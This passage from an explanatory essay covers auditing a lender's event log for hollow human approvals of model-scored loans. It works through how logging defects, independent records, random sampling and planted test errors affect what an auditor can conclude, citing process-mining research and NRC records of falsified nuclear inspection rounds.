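Whether a defect hides hollow approvals or casts doubt on genuine ones determines which of the auditor's conclusions become unreliable. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 approvals are hollow, and the lender's auditor flags every approval with an open time under a minute. This test flags 90% of the hollow approvals and clears 95% of the genuine ones.

1. There are 200 hollow approvals and 800 genuine ones.
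2. The test flags 0.90 × 200 = 180 hollow approvals and misses 20.
3. It flags 0.05 × 800 = 40 genuine approvals and clears 760.
4. Of the 220 flags, 180 are right, which is 82%.
5. Of the 780 cleared approvals, 20 are hollow, which is 2.6%.

Now suppose that some officers review applications on paper and enter their decisions together at the end of the day, opening each file only to click "Approve". This makes 30% of the genuine approvals look instant:

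1. The test flags all 0.30 × 800 = 240 of these approvals.
2. It also flags 5% of the other 560 genuine approvals, which is 28.
3. The total number of false alarms is 240 + 28 = 268.
4. The test still flags 180 hollow approvals, so 180 of 448 flags are right, or 40%.

An auditor who treated every flag as proof of a hollow approval would now be wrong more than half the time. The approvals that the test clears are still fairly reliable, because only 20 of the 552 (3.6%) are hollow.

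Automatic file openings mainly damage the other side of the result. Suppose officers enter their decisions on time, but software opens some files early and disguises half of the 180 hollow approvals that the test would have caught:

1. The test flags 90 hollow approvals and misses the other 90.
2. The 20 that it would have missed anyway bring the total to 110.
3. It still clears 760 genuine approvals, so it clears 870 in all.
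4. Of these, 110 / 870 = 12.6% are hollow, compared with 2.6% before.

This assumes that the software doesn't also lengthen the open times of the 40 genuine approvals that the test flags. On that assumption, 90 of the 130 flags, or 69%, would be right. If the software lengthened half of those 40 open times enough to avoid a flag, 110 of the 890 cleared approvals, or 12.4%, would be hollow, so the assumption makes little difference to the hollow share.

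The general formula for the reliability of a flag is:

share of flags that are right = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Here *h* is the share of approvals that are hollow, *c* is the share of hollow approvals that the test catches, and *f* is the share of genuine approvals that it wrongly flags. In the clean log, this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) = 82%.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *h*, which the auditor usually doesn't know. If only 2% of the approvals were hollow, the same test on a clean log would flag 18 hollow approvals and 49 genuine ones, so 27% of its flags would be right. With late entry, only about 5% would be right. Defects that cause false alarms are therefore most damaging in offices where nearly everyone does the work properly.

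The 90% and 95% are invented figures. To measure them for a real log, someone would have to know which approvals were hollow.

### Defects in combination

Real logs often have several defects at once, and their effects do not simply add up. Suppose the lender has late entry in one branch and automatic file openings in another, so that they affect different approvals:

| | Clean log | Late entry | Automatic openings | Both, in different branches |
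|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow approvals flagged | 180 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Genuine approvals flagged | 40 | 268 | 40 | 268 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 40% | 69% | 25% |
| Hollow approvals cleared | 20 | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| Genuine approvals cleared | 760 | 532 | 760 | 532 |
| Hollow share among cleared approvals | 2.6% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 17.1% |

With both defects, three out of four flags are wrong, and one in six cleared approvals is hollow.

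An auditor who compares the number of flags with last year's may not notice this. If late entry made only 95 of the genuine approvals look instant, instead of 240, the test would flag those 95, about 35 other genuine approvals and 90 hollow ones. That makes 220 flags, the same as in the clean log, but only 41% of them would be correct.

One defect can also hide another. Suppose the software opens every file at least a minute before an officer gets to it. Every file then appears to have been open for at least a minute, so the test flags nothing and misses all 200 hollow approvals. The genuine approvals that officers entered late also pass, because their files appear to have been open for hours. If the lender then fixed only the automatic openings, the number of flags would rise from 0 to 448, and 268 of them would be false alarms caused by late entry and ordinary error.

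Missing links between records can combine with these defects. Sadeghianasl and colleagues give the example of a hospital log that links laboratory tests to a patient's emergency visit but not to the later stay in intensive care. The log then seems to show a long, unexplained wait between the patient's transfer and the first specialist consultation. At the lender, a missing link to the document archive could make an hour of reading look like idle time. If the file had also been opened automatically, the auditor could not tell whether a long open time with no recorded activity meant a careful review or an application waiting in a queue.

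The order in which an auditor corrects the defects therefore affects what the log appears to show before all of them are corrected. It is safer to correct all the known defects before drawing conclusions, and to count the flagged and cleared approvals after each correction.

### How FLAWD could test the comparison

A researcher could test most of the directions in the table by experiment. FLAWD, a language published in 2025, is designed to describe data faults precisely enough for software to reproduce them. According to *A Language to Model and Simulate Data Quality Issues in Process Mining*, it comes with an open-source tool that can randomly insert all the recognized event log imperfection patterns. Comuzzi and colleagues used scripts based on FLAWD to insert their label faults.

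No such test of approvals appears to exist yet, but it could work like this:

1. The researcher simulates 1,000 loan cases and decides in advance which approvals are hollow.
2. A test flags short open times in the clean log, which gives the basic rates of missed hollow approvals and false alarms.
3. FLAWD inserts one defect, such as a shared submission time, into 10% of the events.
4. The researcher runs the test again and counts how many approvals of each kind it now flags.
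5. The researcher repeats this with different random selections, with higher shares of faulty events, and with two defects at once.

If a defect mostly increased the number of hollow approvals that passed, that would support the table's "missed hollow approval" entry for it. The experiment could also show that the direction of a defect's effect reverses above a certain share of faulty events, which we might miss by reasoning alone.

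The results would be only as realistic as the simulation. Late entry at a real lender might be most common at the end of the quarter, when officers are also most likely to rush. A simulation that made entries late at random would not reproduce that connection. Sommers and colleagues criticize existing generators for adding errors to a finished log without regard to how the process ran. They describe an earlier tool, AIR-BAGEL, that links errors to causes such as a particular employee or a system malfunction. Their own method builds the errors into the simulated process.

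That method would also help with software acting under a person's account, which none of the 11 imperfection patterns specifically covers. Sommers and colleagues have already simulated a process for energy contracts in which managers approve contracts in batches. Batched approvals can appear simultaneous in the log, and entries can appear under the wrong employee's name because someone on the previous shift forgot to log out. Some call agents stand in for managers. The simulation doesn't distinguish managers who examine a contract from those who only sign it, so a researcher would have to add that distinction before using the simulation to study hollow approvals.

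### Who has a reason to correct the log

Defects that cast doubt on genuine approvals are more likely to be corrected than defects that hide hollow ones, because someone has to notice a defect and want it fixed. An officer wrongly accused of approving loans in three seconds knows what happened and has good reason to complain. Nobody has the same reason to report a hollow approval that looks genuine. The officer is better off if it stays hidden, the applicant normally can't see the log, and a lender that wants its oversight to look sound gains nothing from correcting the error.

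The lender could therefore end up with a misleading log without falsifying anything. In the case with late entry in one branch and automatic openings in another, the test flags 358 approvals. If officers complain and the lender starts recording when they actually make their decisions, the false alarms from late entry disappear and the number of flags drops to 130. The lender could truthfully report that suspicious approvals had fallen by 64%, even though its officers were working as before and the test was still missing 110 hollow approvals.

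Repairing only the automatic openings, which make oversight look better than it is, would raise the lender's number of flags from 358 to 448. The manager who ordered the repair would then have to explain why oversight seemed to have got worse.

Motives probably have little to do with these defects, since most of those in the table have ordinary technical causes. Developers preload files so that users don't have to wait, and forms record the time of submission because that is the simplest time to record. Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute dirty event data to differing recording conventions or simple system errors in *Efficiently Cleaning Structured Event Logs*, and warn that it can lead to inaccurate answers about where something came from.

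Sommers and colleagues studied a factory process at Omron in which workers scan each product at the start and end of a task, and the system adds the name of the operator responsible for that part of the line. If a colleague helps out, the log still names the usual operator. This design probably saves time on every scan, but it means the operator field records who was supposed to do the work. The same design at a lender would put the assigned officer's name on a colleague's approval, even if nobody intended that.

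Such faults can last through lack of attention. Fluxicon notes that process mining often reveals data problems because nobody may have looked at the data that way before. It adds that showing people the benefits of the analysis gives them an incentive to improve the data. This may help if the organization wants a faster process, but one that expects the analysis to reveal hollow approvals may see little benefit in better data.

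The two explanations are compatible, since an accident can create a defect and an incentive can determine whether anyone repairs it. The evidence for accidental causes is better, because researchers have traced many defects to particular features of software and working habits. The argument about incentives is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about who gains and doesn't show that any particular organization deliberately left a defect unrepaired.

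An auditor can check for selective repair using the lender's list of reported software faults. The auditor would mark each logging fault by whether it made reviews look better or worse, then compare how long the two groups stayed open. If the lender fixed the faults that made reviews look worse within three weeks but left the others open for over a year, the auditor could reasonably ask why. The reason might be innocent, because some faults are harder to fix and developers tend to start with the ones users complain about. The list would also omit any fault that made reviews look better if nobody had reported it.

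## Testing the log against independent evidence

An organization that repairs only the defects it dislikes can end up with a log that looks clean and is still wrong. To guard against this, an auditor can check the log against people who know the software, cases whose history the auditor already knows, and records from other systems. At the lender, the work would go in this order:

1. Trace how the software writes each field, with the people who run it.
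2. Run a known case through the system and compare what the auditor did with what the log recorded.
3. Test the fields that the question depends on.
4. Compare the log with independent records, which come from systems that neither feed the log nor draw on it.
5. Draw a random sample of approvals for close review.
6. Keep the raw log and a list of every repair.
7. Report a range of results under rival assumptions.

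Step 6 starts on the first day, because nobody can get back a raw log that an analyst has overwritten.

### Tracing each field to its source

No single person at the lender is likely to know how a field gets its value. The officers know that they read long files on paper, the developers know that a nightly job writes the approvals, and the database administrator knows which rows the extract left out. For each field, the auditor needs to learn what triggers an entry, which clock supplies the time, whose account it names and who can change it later.

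Fluxicon recommends a session with someone who knows the process, but warns analysts not to let it turn into the analysis itself; they can list interesting remarks about the process for later. After the session, the analyst should follow up every data problem and note which of the original questions it affects. For example, a fault in the payment times matters for finding late approvals but not for measuring open time.

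Learning why a defect arose also helps, because the cause often determines which cases the defect affects. Andrews and colleagues propose a framework for this, called Odigos, which sorts the influences on a log into three "worlds". The personal world contains the people who do the work, design the process or extract the data. The social world contains rules, targets and habits, and the material world contains the software and devices.

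An analyst can use the framework in two directions. To diagnose a known defect, the analyst starts from the log, looks for the direct cause in one of the three worlds, and then asks what in the other two led to it. Suppose that a hospital's log contains fewer patients than the hospital treated. Andrews and colleagues would ask four questions:

- Did staff skip those cases, or handle them without recording them?
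- Did the person who prepared the log filter them out?
- Did the software prevent staff from recording them, or archive them automatically?
- Did staff and the person preparing the log use the same terms differently?

In the paper's hypothetical example, staff recorded every patient, but privacy rules stopped the person preparing the log from releasing some records. The paper also mentions that this person might remove cases to hide them from scrutiny. No check within the log would reveal the removal. At the lender, the auditor could compare the number of loans in the log with the number of payments the bank made. If the bank made 1,040 payments and the log contains 1,000 loans, 40 loans need an explanation.

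The other direction is to predict defects from the organization's circumstances. Australian public hospitals had a financial incentive to move patients out of the emergency department within four hours. Many set up a short-stay unit that was separate in the hospital's software but physically attached to the department. The software could therefore record that a patient had left within four hours when the patient was still under observation next door. Andrews and colleagues reason that such logs should show many departures just before the four-hour limit, and figures published by the Queensland Audit Office in 2015 are consistent with this. The figures are older than the framework, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

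The lender could have a similar problem if it required every file to stay open for at least two minutes. An auditor who knew about the rule would expect many open times just above two minutes, and would not treat those times as evidence that the files had been read.

Eleven experts evaluated an earlier version of Odigos, which is some reason to think its questions are sensible. The evaluation doesn't show that auditors who use the framework find more causes than auditors who simply ask around.

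### Running a known case

People can be mistaken about their own software, so the auditor should check their account by running a case and noting every action. Suppose the auditor does this at the lender with an invented application:

| What the auditor did | Actual time | What the log recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model score the application | 10:00:00 | "Score issued" at 10:00:00 |
| Nothing | – | "File opened" at 10:00:01 |
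| Opened the file and read the payslips | 10:10:00 | Nothing |
| Closed the file without deciding | 10:15:00 | Nothing |
| Approved from the work list | 10:30:00 | "Approved" at 17:00:00 |

The auditor spent five minutes on the file, but the log records an open time of 25,199 seconds, or almost seven hours. This one run shows that the system preloads files, leaves some openings unrecorded and writes approvals on a schedule. An officer describing the system from memory might not have mentioned any of this.

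A single run covers only one route through the system, so the auditor should also refuse an application, leave one until its deadline, let a rule approve one and have a delegate sign another. If the auditor uses a test copy, they have to confirm that its logging settings match the live system's, since developers often switch on extra logging for tests.

### What assessment tools can detect

Software can do much of step 3. Fischer and colleagues' tool checks timestamps for faults, and Queensland University of Technology's *Praeclarus PDQ* is an open-source framework that collects plug-ins for dealing with different faults in process data. A student project, *Extending and Implementing Process Mining Techniques Improving Data Quality*, contributes a plug-in that uses Odigos to analyse the root causes of particular imperfection patterns.

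These tools can find entries that conflict with one another or with an expected format, but they can't check a plausible entry, such as an approval that a script recorded under an officer's account, because they have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, a root-cause tool can identify late entry by staff as a possible cause but can't establish that it happened at the lender.

The research behind such tools also provides little evidence about the defects they miss. Pradhan, Jans and Martin (2025), in *Getting the Data in Shape for Your Process Mining Analysis*, reviewed 260 papers on preparing data for process mining and found that most researchers evaluated their proposals only on real data. Real data is a fair test of whether a tool can handle an actual organization's messy data, but researchers seldom know every fault in it, so they usually can't count the ones a tool missed.

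### Inspection rounds and door records

Staff at several American nuclear power plants made false log entries that looked normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described these entries in Information Notice 92-30, *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992). Operators at these plants walk regular rounds to inspect equipment and log the result for each area.

On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the security department's card-key records. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, for areas he was supposed to inspect, but according to the card-key records he had not entered some of them. An independent team then examined records going back to the start of the plant's full-power licence and found further discrepancies, some of which involved licensed operators.

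Random checks followed at two other plants. Those at Millstone found that several operators had not completed rounds they had logged, while those at Haddam Neck had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice. At Oyster Creek, a random comparison of door records with logged rounds exposed false entries by several more operators. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person was dismissed, and several others resigned or were suspended.

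The notice does not give the number of entries checked or the number found to be false, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. NRC inspectors then investigated the problem nationwide. In a follow-up letter of October 1993, *Verification of Plant Records*, the NRC reported that about 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between door records and logs.

That figure shows the problem was not confined to a few plants, but it is a poor measure of how often operators made false entries. A plant with one discrepancy counts the same as a plant with hundreds, and the NRC notes that sample sizes differed between plants. If one entry in 500 were false everywhere, a check of 100 entries would find at least one false entry only 18% of the time, while a check of 2,000 would find one 98% of the time.

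Some discrepancies may have had causes other than dishonesty. The NRC reports that some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round, not that they had done it themselves. Discipline would not have solved the problem at one plant, where operators could not reasonably finish their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing.

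Electronic logs did not end the practice. NRC (2018) proposed a $145,000 penalty over the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where at least 13 operators failed to complete their rounds between August and October 2016 but entered data in an electronic log as if they had. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* specifies that they entered the data without going into the areas concerned. The NRC knew of no equipment problem missed as a result, so an auditor who judged the rounds by their outcomes would have found nothing wrong.

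Door records are stronger evidence against an inspection than for one. If an operator has no recorded entry to a room, he cannot have inspected it unless he followed a colleague through the door without using his card. Even with a recorded entry, he may have walked straight through without looking at the gauges.

### How much an independent record is worth

The lender has no inspection rounds, but other systems may have recorded parts of a review:

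| Record | What it can support | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Document archive's request log | The officer fetched the payslips | The loan system fetches them automatically |
| Print server's log | The officer printed the file | A colleague printed it for another purpose |
| Telephone system's call list | The officer called the applicant | The call was about something else |
| Door records | The officer was in the building | The officer followed someone in, or worked from home |

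How much such a record should change the auditor's mind depends on how often it appears after genuine and hollow approvals. Suppose that 200 of the lender's 1,000 approvals are hollow, and that the archive has a request for the payslips in 90% of the genuine cases and 20% of the hollow ones:

| | Genuine | Hollow | Hollow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the archive | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| No request | 80 | 160 | 67% |

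If there is a request, the chance that an approval is hollow falls from 20% to 5%, and if there isn't, it rises to 67%. A missing request is a good reason to look more closely, but 80 officers' approvals without one would still be genuine.

A second record helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the print server has the same rates, and that printing and fetching are unrelated once we know whether the approval was genuine. Both records would then be missing for 8 genuine and 128 hollow approvals, so 94% of those approvals would be hollow. But if the print server logs a job whenever the archive receives a request, the figure stays at 67%, and an auditor who treated the records as independent would wrongly put it at 94%.

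The same caution applies to the loan system. If it fetches payslips when it preloads a file, the archive's log only records what the loan system did. The auditor can check this in the known case by looking in the archive for requests made when nobody had opened the file.

### Sampling approvals for close review

Collecting records from four systems and interviewing the officer takes too long to do for every approval. The auditor can instead draw a random sample. Suppose the auditor examines 60 approvals closely and finds no hollow ones. The true rate could still be above zero, because the sample might have missed them by luck. If a share *p* of all approvals is hollow, the chance of drawing 60 genuine ones is:

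(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If the true rate of hollow approvals, *p*, is 4.9%, a sample of 60 has a 5% chance of containing none. A higher rate would make that chance smaller, so an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit, and 3 / 60 is 5%. Getting the limit below 1% would take a sample of 299 approvals with no hollow ones.

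The limit rises quickly if the auditor does find some:

| Hollow approvals found in 60 | Share in the sample | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

This all assumes that the close review is always right. If reviewers recognize only 70% of hollow approvals, the limit after finding none is 4.9% / 0.70, or about 7%. If they recognize half, the limit is almost 10%. They would recognize hardly any if they relied on the log's misleading open times, so they should judge each approval from other evidence before they see its open time.

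Reviewers can also mistake genuine approvals for hollow ones. If they do this with 5% of genuine approvals, they will report, on average, three hollow approvals in a sample of 60 that contains none.

Having two people judge each case separately gives some idea of how reliable the judgements are, though they may disagree more than expected, even on simpler tasks. When the three researchers in the review by Pradhan and colleagues separately judged the relevance of 50 papers by title alone, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.232, where 1 is perfect. For 30 papers judged by title and abstract, it was 0.453. They disagreed on the 50 titles partly because one researcher was deliberately cautious and kept 10 papers that the others rejected. Reviewers of approvals should therefore agree beforehand on how much doubt is enough to call an approval hollow.

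The sample has to include approvals that look fine. In the example with late entry in one branch and automatic openings in another, the test for short open times flagged 358 approvals, of which 90 were hollow, and cleared 642, of which 110 were hollow. An auditor who reviewed only flagged approvals would never meet the larger group. Reviewing 60 from each group would turn up about 15 hollow approvals among the flagged ones and 10 among the cleared ones:

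358 × 15/60 + 642 × 10/60 ≈ 197

The true number is 200. An estimate from a real sample would usually be further off, but the method at least counts the hollow approvals that look genuine in the log.

A sample of 60 approvals can describe the office as a whole but not individual officers, because if the lender has 20 officers, the sample includes only about three approvals for each.

### Repairs and ranges

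For each repair, the auditor should note what they changed, how many rows they changed, what evidence supported the repair and how it affected the result. Suppose the auditor removes automatic file openings after seeing a test application open itself, and the number of flagged approvals rises from 130 to 220. Readers of the report can then see how much the result depends on that repair and can undo it. Correcting "Aproved" to "Approved" might change 12 rows without changing the number of flags, so readers would not need to debate that repair.

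Business Process Incubator's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* warns that people often treat cleaned data as if it were the original. It describes a way to annotate the data with each cleaning step, and advises checking whether the cleaned data is still representative.

Some doubts will remain after every repair. Suppose independent records support 600 of the lender's 1,000 approvals, contradict 150, and leave 250 unresolved. The auditor concludes that the 150 contradicted approvals are hollow, then closely reviews 60 of the unresolved ones and finds that 15 (25%) are hollow, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 37%.

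| Assumption about the 250 unresolved approvals | Hollow approvals | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All are genuine | 150 | 15% |
| They resemble the 60 reviewed | 189 to 243 | 19% to 24% |
| All are hollow | 400 | 40% |

The range from 15% to 40% requires no assumption about the unresolved approvals, while the narrower range depends on the close review. Both ranges depend on the 600 supported approvals being genuine. If the auditor also reviewed 60 of those approvals and found none hollow, up to 4.9% of the 600, or 29 approvals, could still be hollow. That would raise the top of the narrower range to about 27%.

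Some practitioners, including Anne Rozinat, who wrote Fluxicon's guide to data problems, think analysts can work with imperfect logs. An editorial by del Río Ortega, Beerepoot and colleagues (2025) gives her view in its title, *Process Mining Without Perfect Data? Anne Rozinat Says Yes!* The lender's example supports her, provided the auditor knows where the log is weak. If the lender claimed that officers properly examined 95% of its loans, the claim would be false under every assumption in the table. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether the hollow share is 20% or 23%.

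### Planting wrong recommendations

When the scoring model is right, a careful officer and a careless one both approve, so their decisions look the same. The lender can tell them apart by planting an error. It could create an application that states a monthly income of 3,100 euros, attach payslips that show 2,100, and have the model recommend approval. An officer who compares the two figures has a reason to refuse, but one who clicks without looking will approve.

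Suppose officers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. The other 12 approvals are not all hollow, because careful people also overlook things. If hollow approvals never catch an error, then:

share caught = share of genuine approvals × share of errors that a careful officer catches

If careful officers catch 90% of such errors, the share of genuine approvals is 0.70 / 0.90, or 78%. If they catch 80%, the share is 88%. The lender could measure the catch rate by giving officers a set of files and telling them that some contain mistakes. The officers would probably read more closely than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high and the estimated share of genuine approvals too low.

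The share caught is also uncertain because it comes from only forty tests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so even if the 90% is exactly right, the share of approvals that are genuine could be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

Independent evidence can show whether a person's examination changes the outcome when it should, which no event log can show. It can also show whether officers are able to refuse at all. For example, an officer may notice that the income is wrong but have no way to reject the recommendation. A long open time in the log would hide this fault in the system.

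If each test took as long as the review in Case A, 40 tests would take 500 minutes of officers' time, more than a full working day. Somebody would also have to write convincing documents, and the lender would need to block the payments and keep the invented loans out of its accounts and statistics. The applicants have to be invented because a false recommendation on a real application could lead to someone being denied a loan or given one they can't afford.

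Officers may also resent being tricked, or start looking for tests. Telling them that tests happen, but not when, is fairer than secrecy, though it may make them more careful. Frequent tests have the same effect. If real errors affect one application in 200 and planted ones affect one in 25, officers see mistakes far more often than usual, and the results will probably make them look better at catching errors than they normally are.

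### What to record from now on

Much of this detective work is necessary only because the loan system records so little about each approval. A better record would separate facts that the present log runs together. The table shows what it might contain for Case A, if the system still wrote approvals to the log at 17:00, and for a loan that a rule approved:

| Field | Case A | Loan approved by a rule |
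|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the review | 10:05:10 to 10:17:40 | None |
| Time of the decision | 10:17:40 | 10:02:01 |
| Time of entry in the log | 17:00:00 | 17:00:00 |
| Who or what acted | Named officer, by a click in this case | Approval program |
| Reason for automatic approval | None | Rule 12, small loan with a high score |
| Evidence displayed | Application, payslips, credit report | None |

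Each review needs its own start and end times, because an officer may return to a file more than once. If the officer reads on paper, the system could let them enter the times, but it should mark those times as self-reported.

The list of evidence should cover what the system displayed on screen, not just what it loaded. It should include the version of each document, because if the applicant replaced a payslip a week later, the current one is not the one the officer saw. The record should also show whether the screen offered a way to refuse.

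The nuclear operators' confusion about their signatures suggests another easy improvement. The lender can state next to the "Approve" button what a click means, for example that the officer personally examined the payslips and was free to refuse. An officer who clicks when that isn't true can't later say that the meaning was unclear.

More detailed records also mean closer surveillance of staff, and officers can game them just as they can game open time. A hurried officer can open every document and then answer email instead of reading them. The record of that approval could match Case A's in every field.

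Software can record what it showed the officer and what the officer did next, but it cannot record the judgement in between. Eye-tracking cameras would not solve this problem, because a person can look at a payslip without noticing that the income is wrong. An experienced officer might notice the error at a glance, or might realize it later with no file open.
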